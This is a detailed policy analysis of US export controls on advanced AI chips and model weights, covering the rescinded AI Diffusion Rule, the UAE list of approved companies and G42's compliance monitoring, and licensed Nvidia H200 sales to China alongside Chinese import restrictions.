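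To store the most advanced models, a company had to keep their weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to copy the weights in six months or less, the company could offer only a narrow, reviewed interface through it. Copying a one-terabyte model in six months takes only about 63 kilobytes per second, far below the speed of a home internet connection, so this restriction would have covered almost any ordinary connection to a machine holding a large model.

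A company that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide, and BIS could also refuse it licenses. Unlike the 2024 program, the rule listed grounds for revoking approval, but they were broad. A company with data centers in 20 countries could lose its approval everywhere because of a failure in one.

### The case for the rule

BIS argued that sending advanced chips or models abroad always carries some risk of theft or resale, even in an allied country with strong export controls. It also had evidence that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was needed. But BIS saw drawbacks to keeping the technology at home. It argued that foreign companies would find uses that American ones would miss, and that American developers needed large sites abroad to keep their lead.

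BIS chose to spread the technology under American security terms. Small orders would go through with little trouble, and medium-sized ones would need a license. Anyone who wanted a very large cluster in a middle-tier country would have to accept audits, limits on use and the removal of Chinese equipment. The delay built into the quotas would also give governments about a year to learn what each generation of models could do before the clusters needed to train them became common.

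This strategy depended on how much buyers wanted American chips. A cloud company in India would accept an American audit and give up Huawei equipment only if it couldn't get comparable chips on easier terms. While buyers had no such alternative, certification could give foreign companies a reason to improve their security, which a plain export ban could not.

### Objections and replies

American AI companies and US allies protested that the rule could make the United States less competitive and undermine innovation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*.

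For a chip maker, the country caps threatened sales in most of the world, and the worldwide license requirement added paperwork even for harmless customers. One reply is that a cap doesn't reduce total sales while demand exceeds supply. With memory for AI chips sold out, a chip maker would have sold in Texas any chip it could not sell in Warsaw. This is a good answer while the shortage lasts, but it does less to address the longer-term worry that the rule would have steered sales toward a few giant American cloud companies. Some of these, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips, so a chip maker has good reason to want other customers.

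Allies in the middle tier objected instead to their placement. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, although all 27 share a single market. BIS named two criteria for the top tier: measures against diversion, and an environment in which companies would use advanced AI to further the shared interests of the United States and its allies. It did not explain how it had judged each country against these criteria, so a government left out could not tell what it would have to fix.

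Defenders of the rule could reply that these countries would still have had plenty of chips. Their governments could negotiate for a higher cap, their companies could apply for national authorizations, and American companies could build on their territory. By 2027, three national holders in Poland could have had nearly a million H100s between them. This answers the complaint about quantity but not the one about sovereignty, because every large data center would have belonged either to a foreign company or to a local one that reported its customers to the US government. Poland would also have had to maintain its arrangement with Washington or risk losing approval for all of them.

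Other critics expected buyers who couldn't get enough American chips to turn to China, but China had few to sell, because Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory and China's own AI companies wanted Huawei's chips too. The Trump administration also tried to deter buyers from using Chinese chips. On the day it dropped the rule, BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports in *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

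The argument would have grown stronger over time, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to narrow the gap in memory considerably by 2028, the year after the quotas ended. A country that felt rationed in 2025 might also have started planning for Chinese suppliers well before those suppliers could deliver. The caps looked safe for the three years they covered, but riskier as a permanent policy.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

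BIS abandoned the rule in a press release on May 13, 2025, calling the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. The web page for the announcement said that the Commerce Department had "announced" a rescission, but the attached document said it had "initiated" one. The difference mattered because an agency normally has to issue a new rule to remove an old one, and BIS had not done so.

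In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress and the head of the GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to reject it.

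In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the GAO answered on May 12, 2026, that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Congress should have received. The order was final, applied to every company, had future effect and in practice suspended duties such as licensing and reporting. The GAO rejected the Commerce Department's argument that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. The GAO did not review the planned rescission because it was not yet a final decision, and it added that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

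Companies therefore faced a law that still contained a worldwide certification system the responsible agency refused to run. The GAO's finding changed little in practice. According to Pillsbury, BIS had not sent the press release to Congress and gave no sign of whether it would. Miller & Chevalier found that BIS was still following its non-enforcement policy in mid-2026.

BIS had meanwhile sent a final rule to replace the Diffusion Rule to the White House budget office, which reviews major regulations. It submitted the rule on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the plan as rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and creating a more streamlined framework for secure exports of American AI technology. In July 2026, US officials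 said there would be no replacement.

The formal rescission took effect on November 19, 2026, as part of the rule on remote access. BIS removed several license exceptions and the control on model weights, and went back to requiring licenses only for certain countries. Morrison Foerster points to two provisions that BIS kept. One lets private companies receive advanced chips without a license to develop, manufacture or store them, provided the final customers are outside D:5 and Macau. The other extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips from a limited group of countries to every destination.

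The second provision matters more for other countries' control over their own computing. A Taiwanese-made H100 in Poland no longer needs a US license, but it remains subject to US export rules. If BIS later decides to restrict chips going to Poland, it can add Poland to the license requirement without first extending its jurisdiction. It did this for five other countries in the same November rule.

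## The United Arab Emirates' list of approved companies

After BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the US government began settling access to AI chips country by country. The clearest example is its arrangement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In July 2026, BIS published a list of ten companies that can receive AI chips in the UAE without a license. Eight are American. The other two are Emirati, and BIS gave them nine months to "become U.S. companies".

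### A better status, except for AI chips

Until July 10, 2026, the UAE belonged to Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. BIS then removed it from both groups and added it to A:5, a group of close partners that includes India, South Korea and many European countries (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026).

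BIS gave mainly military and commercial reasons. It cited the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investments in the United States. It also praised the UAE's own export controls and mentioned that a US export control officer works in the country.

Exporters can ship many sensitive goods to A:5 countries under the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) license exception if they keep records and meet other conditions. The UAE's new A:5 status would also have let almost every buyer in the country receive AI chips without a license, because BIS was then enforcing its chip license requirement only for certain Group D countries outside A:5. To prevent this, BIS explicitly kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only the recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of its regulations.

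An exporter can use the exemption only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, but the purchaser and any intermediary don't have to be. For example, an unlisted trading company in Dubai could buy chips for Microsoft's data center, but Microsoft could not receive chips for an unlisted Emirati company to use.

This condition probably doesn't apply to cloud customers. BIS normally defines an end user as someone who receives the goods and ultimately uses them, and a customer who rents chips over a network never receives them. BIS's separate controls on end uses still apply after approval. According to Morrison Foerster, these controls have covered data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies since November 2026.

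### Who is on the list

| Group | Members | AI chips without a license | Other sensitive goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Emirati AI companies | G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| American companies and their subsidiaries | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | Yes | None |

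G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group that builds data centers and AI systems, and Core42 is its cloud business. The approval for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) still listed the same ten companies in late August.

The state-backed investment firm MGX isn't on the list, but BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that it intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX to ship chips and servers to the UAE. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), points out that this statement isn't in the regulation itself, so such shipments still need a license.

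BIS approves companies for this list, whereas its validated end user program approves individual sites. It left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, and a note allows deliveries to any of their addresses in the UAE. The note refers only to goods shipped under STA, which neither company can use, so the wording looks like a drafting mistake.

Other companies can apply by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can each veto a validated end user, have no formal role. BIS says it will consider US national security and foreign policy interests, along with the applicant's record and its ability to comply.

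The regulation sets no security standard for the companies' data centers, requires no inspections or regular reports from them, and doesn't limit the number of chips they can receive without a license. It also gives no grounds or procedure for removing a company. BIS doesn't explain why it chose these eight American companies and not others, such as Anthropic. The list works as a certificate for exporters, because being listed is enough to establish that a recipient is approved, but outsiders can't tell what any of the ten companies had to prove.

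BIS expects the rule to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### The April 2027 deadline

The approval of G42 and Core42 ends on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. According to BIS's explanation of the rule, the two companies will have to apply for approval if they haven't become US companies by then. The regulation itself doesn't include that condition and ends the approval automatically unless BIS announces otherwise. G42 will therefore need BIS to act before the deadline even if it restructures in time.

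Morgan Lewis notes that BIS doesn't define what it means to become a US company. Under the loosest reading, G42 could register a new parent company in Delaware and keep the same owners and managers. A stricter reading would require G42 to move its headquarters, because BIS's other chip rules usually depend on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. The strictest would require American owners to hold a majority of the shares.

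G42 appears to be taking the strict readings seriously. *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, an article on the technology news site TNW, relays a September 2026 Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks.

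Any such sale would be politically delicate because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The company already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but BIS evidently wants more than American investment.

The vague wording gives BIS a lot of bargaining power. BIS can accept a nominal change if relations are good in April, or insist on American control if they aren't. The vagueness also makes planning difficult for G42, which has to order chips and raise money for buildings that will take years to fill.

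TNW argue that American ownership is the only structure that wouldn't need renewing. That is true of the current list, because the American companies' approvals have no expiry date. But those approvals depend on a regulation that BIS can amend at any time. Export control law exempted the July rule from the usual advance notice and public comment, and BIS could also remove a company without them.

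### What the UAE offered in return

The list carries out part of a framework on technology cooperation that the two governments signed in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. They planned a 5-gigawatt AI site in the city, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. The full site would draw about four times as much power as the computers at Colossus 2 in Memphis.

The partnership allows the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW. The Diffusion Rule's basic cap was about 50,000 H100s per country over three years.

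In return, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. UAE Preferred reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised that the company would match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE.

G42 had begun meeting American demands well before the framework. Confino (2023) reports in *'We cannot work with both sides'* that the company decided to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers after the Biden administration flagged its Chinese ties as a security risk. Peng later said that G42 had also sold all its investments in China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and received a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

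Even so, the chips came slowly. The US government had reportedly left G42 out of a first export deal, and in October 2025 the company was still arguing that it could safely house and own advanced chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). A month later, US officials cleared G42 for 35,000 Nvidia GB300-class systems. A year after that, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the first 200 megawatts of the site as expected in 2026.

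### What G42's compliance system checks

G42 keeps advanced American chips inside what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment. It says that it controls who can enter the building or log in, screens staff, continuously monitors and logs activity, and separates regulated machines from others. It also says that these controls follow the principles of NIST 800-53, but its own statement is a weaker assurance than the yearly outside assessment in the Diffusion Rule.

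In early 2026, G42 announced that it would add an "assurance framework" to check three things:

- Location: whether the chips are where they should be and under G42's physical control.
- Use: whether each deployment and its end use are authorized, with continuous visibility for regulators.
- Workloads: how customers use the computing power, through cryptographic tracking at the level of individual "tokens".

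G42 doesn't define "token" in the announcement. In AI the word usually means a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, but in security it can mean a digital credential. Tracking pieces of text would measure how much work a model did, while tracking credentials would help show who had access.

G42 runs both systems itself. It says the US and UAE governments guided the design of the first. In a press release on its chip approval, G42 describes that system as approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the new monitoring "unprecedented" and told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that it would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of US export rules.

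G42's announcement names no independent assessor, and it doesn't explain what data US officials will receive or whether they can check that data against another source. If they see only summaries that G42 prepares, they are still largely relying on the company's own account. Raw logs and unannounced visits would give them much stronger evidence.

When the Commerce Department authorized chips for G42 in 2025, it made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urges the department to publish these requirements so that other companies know what to build. BIS normally attaches such conditions to a license, but G42 can now buy chips without one, and the July rule doesn't specify whether the 2025 requirements apply to the new chips. The April deadline may fill this gap in practice, since a company that needs a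 favorable decision within months has a strong reason to keep its monitoring running. A permanent approval would remove that incentive unless BIS wrote the requirements into the approval.

### Emirati soil, American terms

The Abu Dhabi site will be on Emirati land, but the UAE has limited control over who owns the site's chips, who can monitor them and whether more will arrive.

If G42 becomes an American company, or if its approval lapses, no Emirati company will be left on the list unless BIS adds one. The UAE government could still own chips through its agencies, whose approval has no end date. It could build a cluster for its ministries or armed forces, though it might have trouble hiring an unlisted local contractor to run it.

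The UAE has agreed to let American officials see how G42 uses its chips, but it can't monitor the American data centers that Emirati money helps to build in the same way. The two governments have very unequal powers over the resulting computers, although Peng has described the matched investments as "symmetry".

As with a validated end user, losing approval would leave G42's existing chips running and affect only new deliveries. But the Abu Dhabi site is mostly unbuilt, so BIS has power over most of its future capacity.

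The UAE's leaders accepted these terms knowingly. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior executive at Core42, told The National (2024) that because the technology comes from the United States, his company could gain a "first-mover advantage" by building an environment that the US government trusted. The UAE also wants to sell AI services abroad, and a large site built soon on American terms may be more valuable for that purpose than a smaller one under full national control. Huawei had few chips to offer as an alternative.

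The UAE had some leverage of its own. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) connects the July rule with the country's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. According to TNW, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. But this leverage could shrink when the war ends or a new US administration takes office, regardless of how well G42 protected its chips.

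### Critics and their answers

American critics worry less about chips leaving Abu Dhabi than about who will rent them. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports their fear that the computing power could be leased to Beijing. G42's past adds to this concern. A US lawmaker earlier urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on the company over its links to China, although G42 denied the press report behind the request and said it had been aligning with American partners since 2022.

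Helberg answered at the February hearing that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its ties with China. Al Kaissi, by then Core42's chief executive, dismissed some of the criticism as inaccurate. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42 believes the new status will improve security.

Helberg's answer deals with G42's own investments and suppliers, but the critics are worried about its customers, and only the monitoring system can address that. American ownership would help less than it might seem, because a front company can deceive an American cloud provider too. However, American courts and investigators could more easily reach a US parent if something went wrong.

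Some critics also question why the UAE got the chips. A report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee counts at least ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after Emirati investors invested in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurency company connected to President Trump's family. The staff write that this raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. At the February hearing, Democrats asked about a firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon buying 49% of the company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the July rule.

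Helberg rejected the suggestion that the UAE had bought access it could not otherwise have had, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips. No investigation has found improper conduct, according to TNW. The order of events doesn't show whether the UAE bought access, since the administration had strategic reasons to favor it anyway. But BIS made the accusation harder to answer by keeping its requirements secret. If BIS had published a standard and an assessor's finding that G42 met it, outsiders could judge whether the approval was based on security.

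### Saudi Arabia and other partners

Saudi Arabia received similar terms in 2025 but has no list of approved companies. The Commerce Department authorized advanced Nvidia chips for the Saudi AI company Humain under the same unpublished "security and reporting requirements" it set for G42. The law firm Morgan Lewis calls the UAE's arrangement "bespoke" and expects it to be the template if Washington offers comparable treatment to other Gulf countries.

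The Saudi arrangements are easier to assess in one respect, because the Commerce Department approved an outside security consultant, the professional services firm Alvarez & Marsal, for the AI chips in the Shaheen III supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), in which the firm discloses this role, also discloses that its team helped to design and build G42's Regulated Technology Environment while working at another firm. The team isn't checking its own work at the Saudi university, but BIS would need a different assessor for G42 if it wanted an independent one. The overlap also suggests that few people have experience with these systems.

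The five countries that BIS brought under license requirements in November 2026 have neither a list nor a framework like the UAE's. Their exemption for companies with US headquarters is broader than the UAE's, which covers only the eight American companies on the list. However, the five countries' exemption depends on reports that the July rule doesn't require. In all six countries, American companies are the most likely to avoid needing a license.

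### Choosing partners through trade and diplomacy

The Trump administration has two broader programs for choosing partners in AI, neither of which involves certification. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 offered American AI technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", as Miller & Chevalier quote it.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order the same month, is meant to deliver this technology as "full-stack" packages of chips, data centers, models and applications. Groups of companies propose packages and name the countries they want to sell to. The Commerce Department then chooses which proposals the government will support, so the government selects sellers first and foreign partners only through them. Chosen packages must still comply with export controls, and a buyer that needs a chip license still needs one after joining.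 In July 2026, Morgan Lewis still described the program as part of the administration's export policy.

Pax Silica, by contrast, is a coalition of governments. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to finished chips. Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026) names seven original signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The coalition had grown to 24 members by June 2026, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). Helberg, who leads the initiative, said it would keep expanding "in a way that we think makes sense for the group". His description leaves membership to diplomatic judgment, with no test that an applicant could prepare for.

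On November 15, 2026, ten members including the UAE, Qatar and India signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets up five working groups, one of them on technology security. Saudi Arabia did not sign. The State Department had announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

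The closest thing the coalition has to certification is a planned cargo system in Panama, for which the State Department has offered up to $50 million. It would verify shipments cryptographically and speed qualifying cargo through customs. Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed contractor by mid-November. G42 hopes other Pax Silica countries will copy its monitoring framework, and Helberg has said the system might spread across the coalition.

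Membership doesn't currently bring easier access to chips. The day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, BIS, citing the risk of diversion, filed the rule that made Singaporean companies apply for licenses.

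## Nvidia's H200 in China: American laboratory tests and Chinese approval

Unlike the UAE, which negotiated for years to get American AI chips, China's government has restricted imports of chips that the United States had agreed to sell. In January 2026, BIS created a way to license exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, on conditions that include tests by an independent American laboratory. But Chinese buyers also need their own government's permission to bring the chips into the mainland, and by November 2026 the government had let in only a small share.

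### From presumed refusal to case-by-case review

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been reviewing applications to send advanced AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning officials refuse unless there is a strong reason not to. President Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026), Nvidia promised the US government 25% of the revenue in return. BIS wrote the change into the regulations on January 15, 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

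The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, which often limits how fast it can run a large model. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The other chip BIS gives as an example, AMD's MI325X, is close to both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 far exceeds them, at about 36,000 and 8,000. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit chips it had already decided to allow.

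Officials review license applications case by case and can still refuse them, and a license for one order doesn't carry over to the next, so the rule doesn't certify buyers. The only certificate comes from the laboratory and covers the chips in a single shipment.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if the chips come from a third country or go to a Chinese company's data center elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. An American laboratory can test them there, and the government can collect its share through a 25% import tariff on such chips, which Trump announced the day before the rule took effect.

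### A volume limit tied to American sales

An exporter has to show that its shipments of a chip to China and Macau since the chip's launch total no more than half of its shipments to US customers for use in the United States. For example, if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. BIS measures both totals in TPP, but for a single model this gives the same result as counting chips. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would have no allowance.

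BIS wrote that it wants to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The limit helps by guaranteeing that American customers have at least twice as many of any approved chip as Chinese customers. But it applies to each model separately, so the total China can buy grows with every model that qualifies, and the rule doesn't cap that total.

The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make equally advanced chips for American users. An outsider would find the second promise hard to check, because it depends on what TSMC would have made instead. It also covers only the foundries that make the logic wafers, not the makers of memory, which was scarcer in 2026. The first promise would still apply if memory used in an H200 for China delayed an American order.

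### What the exporter must find out about the buyer

BIS requires the exporter to collect several assurances from the Chinese company that will receive the chips:

- Physical security: a description of how the company protects the site.
- Customer checks: a description of the know-your-customer procedures that will keep military, intelligence and weapons users, and companies under US sanctions or on the Entity List, from using the chips remotely.
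- Remote users: a list of the intended cloud customers that are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent company there.
- Models: if the company rents out computing power, confirmation that it won't transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license without BIS's permission. It must also not give barred users access, even indirectly, to "any algorithm trained on" the chips.

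A list of remote users makes sense for a foreign data center with a few Chinese tenants, but for Alibaba's or Tencent's cloud business it would include nearly every customer that rents the chips. The rule sets no minimum size, as in the 2024 data center program, so a startup that plans to rent one chip for an afternoon belongs on the list. The list covers only intended customers, and the rule doesn't require updates after the chips arrive, although BIS can add reporting conditions to a license.

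The conditions on models are even harder to apply. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would prevent Alibaba from doing this with a model trained on licensed H200s unless BIS agreed, because the company can't name everyone who will download it. A public chatbot raises a similar problem, since a Chinese army officer could use it. BIS doesn't explain how officials would find out which chips a company had used to train a model.

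BIS says it will "routinely confirm" parts of what exporters certify, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. The rule doesn't require visits to the Chinese sites, so BIS relies mainly on a Chinese company's own descriptions to check conditions that depend on the company's behavior after delivery.

### How the laboratory test works

In its license application, the exporter declares the chip's specifications and promises to provide a laboratory certificate before export. If BIS grants the license, the laboratory examines each shipment and certifies to the exporter that the declared specifications are accurate. The exporter can ship once it has filed this certificate with BIS.

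A laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and test the chips there. No company from Macau or a D:5 country such as China may control it. The laboratory can't own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or gain anything from the export except its testing fee. It also needs enough expertise to confirm the chips' specifications.

| Property the exporter declares | What it means | Limit in the rule | Must the laboratory confirm it? |
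|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | Arithmetic speed | Below 21,000 | Yes |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | Speed of exchange with memory | Below 6,500 GB/s | Yes |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Speed of exchange with other chips and devices | None | Yes |
| Co-packaged DRAM capacity | Amount of memory built into the chip's package | None | Yes |
| Peak power consumption | Power drawn at full arithmetic speed | None | Not specifically |

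The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory and gives BIS its name and address. BIS doesn't accredit laboratories in advance, and the rule names none. Nor does the rule define the expertise a laboratory needs, though BIS could have required accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason" by writing to an exporter or posting a notice on its website. It then returns to presuming denial of license applications from any exporter using that laboratory, until the exporter tells BIS it has chosen another.

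The ban on financial stakes removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the laboratory still depends on its client for business. Very few companies make these chips, so a laboratory that failed a shipment from Nvidia might lose most of its future work. An assessor chosen by BIS and paid from a common fund would be more independent.

The laboratory has to review every shipment, but it can test a sample instead of every chip. It chooses the sample itself, so an exporter can't submit only chips it knows will pass. The rule sets no sample size, and a small sample could miss a problem that affects only a few chips. If 1% of the chips in a large shipment were faster than declared, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time. This is probably a minor weakness for shipments that come straight from Nvidia, because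 chips of one model are nearly identical and Nvidia would risk a great deal by mixing in others.

A good test can establish that the sampled chips match their description. This stops an exporter from shipping a more powerful chip under the H200's name or quietly making the H200 faster. But even a test at the chip's highest available speed doesn't prove that it can't run faster, because a manufacturer can limit performance with firmware that someone might later replace. To confirm that a chip stays "at or below" its declared performance, the laboratory would also need design documents or close inspection of the hardware. This matters more for chips that a manufacturer has cut down to meet a limit than for the H200, which Nvidia sells at its full specification.

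Laboratory tests can't show where the chips go afterward or who uses them. An H200 bound for a Chinese military laboratory would pass as easily as one bound for a video app. Location checks built into the chips might help show where they go, but the January rule doesn't require them. The scheme's most rigorous check therefore measures the performance of a well-known product, which was hardly in dispute, while the scheme relies on the buyer's paperwork to address the main security concern.

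### Chinese security checks

Chinese officials worry about a different risk, that the United States could spy on or disable chips it has sold. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden function that gives an outsider access or control. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk and submit evidence. It cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or "kill switches". The regulator published no test results to support or refute its suspicion.

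Several months later, officials restricted foreign chips whether or not they had any known flaw. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new guidance required data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

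China also has lists of approved domestic products. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state testing body that the security firm Recorded Future has linked to the Ministry of State Security, publishes lists of "secure and reliable" products for government buyers. The first, in December 2023, covered operating systems, databases and 18 central processors, all the processors being from Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the industry ministry had for the first time added AI chips from Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, to a separate government procurement list.

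The evaluation center's list works as a certificate. The center publishes each product's name, developer and grade, but describes its criteria only in general terms. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that applicants submit complete development documents and code, and that the center gives great weight to how much of the design and production takes place in China. A foreign chip could therefore do badly even if it had no hidden functions.

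A technical reason for judging a chip partly by its origin is that no practical test can rule out a hidden function in the H200's 80 billion transistors or its firmware. An evaluator with all the design files would have a better chance of finding a hidden function, but Nvidia is unlikely to give its files to a Chinese state laboratory. Asking who designed the chip is much easier. But a rule that favors Chinese origin also helps Chinese chipmakers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the policy is meant to protect security and how much is meant to support domestic industry.

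BIS also relies on nationality when it requires the laboratory to be American, but the two governments are checking different things. BIS wants to know that the chip is no more powerful than declared and that certain people won't use it. Chinese officials want to know that no foreign government can secretly access or control it, so a tracking feature that would reassure BIS would confirm their fears. An American laboratory's certificate does nothing to reassure them, because the laboratory answers to the government they distrust and doesn't look for hidden functions.

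### What BIS approved and what China received

BIS licenses are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to release the records for China. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that, according to the records, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million, so BIS had approved about one in four.

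EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers. ByteDance and Tencent, with their subsidiaries, each had approval for 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Alibaba, the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video company Kuaishou had 75,000 each, the search company Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped".

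Together, the approved chips would have had more than ten times the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger.

Four of these buyers (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD) are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. According to Inquisitr, the department added some of them only after BIS had approved their licenses. Being on the list doesn't make a company a "military end user" under BIS's rules, so the approvals weren't automatically improper. But two US departments reached different conclusions about the same companies, and the January rule doesn't require BIS to follow the Defense Department's view.

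The review may also have been less demanding than the rule suggests. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. According to Stanciuc, two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. If so, the other departments had much less power here than in the VEU program, where each can veto an approval.

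Few chips had reached the mainland by July 14, 2026, when Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). In August, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each recently received about 10,000 H200s. Its sources said that the United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but that Beijing wanted the chips kept outside the mainland to support Chinese chipmakers (summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026)). The 100,000 figure is higher than the 75,000 Nvidia chips in the House records, possibly because BIS approved more after May.

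Chinese officials also decided case by case whether to allow imports to the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). But China published no equivalent of the BIS rule to tell buyers what they had to prove. Most of what outsiders know about the Chinese policy comes from unnamed sources.

The two governments' policies left very few places to put the chips. BIS presumptively denies export licenses for Chinese companies' data centers outside China and Macau, while Beijing wanted most of the chips off the mainland. Hong Kong satisfied both policies, because BIS has treated it as part of China since 2020 and it has its own customs border with the mainland. However, Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

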